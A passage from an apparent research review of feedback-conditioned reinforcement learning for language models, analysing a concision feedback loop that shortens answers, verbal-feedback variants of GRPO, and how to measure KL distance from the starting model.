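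The 68.5% is almost the same as the offline model's ordinary result on this test, 68.7%, so the control test probably used the model before online training. The test would be worth repeating after online training, when most of the sampled answers come from requests for praise. The theory predicts that the meaning of harsh criticism will have drifted by then if the critic is unreliable.

### Answers that keep getting shorter

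Some of the positive critiques praised an answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues included these critiques in the requests, answers became shorter during online training and the training loss became unstable. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which short answers are praised for concision and training on them makes the next answers even shorter. When they removed requests that concerned length, answers grew steadily longer, as they also tend to do under GRPO.

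The fixed-label formula shows how a mild preference can have this effect. Suppose that the trainer always requests praise for concision, that answer lengths are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and that the chance of earning the praise is proportional to $e^{-\lambda n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. One exact round multiplies the old distribution by this factor, which leaves $s$ unchanged and moves the average length $m$ to

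$$m_{t+1} = m_t - \lambda s^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, an answer 100 tokens longer receives the praise about 10% less often. If $s$ is 200 tokens, the average length falls by 40 tokens each round, so five rounds shorten it from 600 tokens to 400. The decline slows once the shortest answers start losing praise because they contain mistakes, or once the critic rates all the answers as equally concise.

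Of these comparisons, this experiment comes closest to testing the theory's prediction about repeated rounds. The model's behaviour can worsen even if the critic makes no mistakes, since the short answers may well be concise. The problem comes from requesting the same trait in every round. The experiment also weakens the argument that written feedback keeps a model from exploiting its critic, because the written request itself pushed the model toward worse behaviour.

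### Feedback inside reinforcement learning

Several methods from 2026 combine written feedback with reinforcement learning. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails, because all the rewards are equal. *MulFeRL* (2026) addresses this by giving the model verbal feedback on its failed answers. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes a draft, receives a judge's comments and writes a refined version. GRPO then trains the model on these responses so that it improves even without feedback at test time.

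These newer methods give the model a critique of an existing answer and have it write a better one, whereas the conditional loop's trainer specifies the critique an answer should receive before the answer is written. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that conditional methods, including that of Luo and colleagues, train on a failed attempt as a whole, conditioned on the critique it received, without using the critique to work out which parts of the attempt were to blame.

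### Distance, variety and longer runs

None of the four main comparisons shows how far each method moves the model from $p_0$ to reach the same reward. Lu and colleagues use perplexity as a stand-in, but it captures only part of the distance. If $q$ is the trained model, then per token

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \ln(\text{perplexity of } q\text{'s samples under } p_0) - H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution. In the toxicity task, Quark's lower perplexity amounts to 0.13 nats per token compared with PPO. If Quark's entropy were also 0.13 nats lower, the two models would be equally far from $p_0$. The calculation is approximate in any case, because a larger version of GPT-2 measured the perplexity. In the summarisation task, the starting model itself measured the perplexity, but Abadal Lloret and colleagues always chose the most likely next token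 at test time, so those summaries don't represent the model's full distribution.

A direct measurement would take little compute. At several points in training, one could sample outputs from each model, score them and average $\ln q(y) - \ln p_0(y)$. Plotting the score against this average would show which method diverges more from $p_0$ at the same reward.

The runs were also short by the standards of the theory. Quark's toxicity run had 16 rounds of exploration, and the ALT experiments lasted between 6 and 20 rounds. In dialogue training, the share of responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated harmless and very helpful rose almost steadily over 20 rounds, so that loop may not have been near a fixed point. In mathematics, Luo and colleagues' model and the GRPO baseline both reached their peak accuracy within about 30 steps. A flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that a model has reached a fixed point,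 because the style, length and variety of its answers can keep changing, as the runs with concise answers showed.

The theory predicts that a well-fitted loop keeps equally good outputs in their original proportions, while plain policy gradient favours whichever is already more common. Luo and colleagues' accuracy figures can't test this because, like the summarisation results, they come from always choosing the most likely next token. A test would require sampling many answers to each problem from both trained models, sorting the correct ones by solution method, and comparing the proportions of each method with those under $p_0$.
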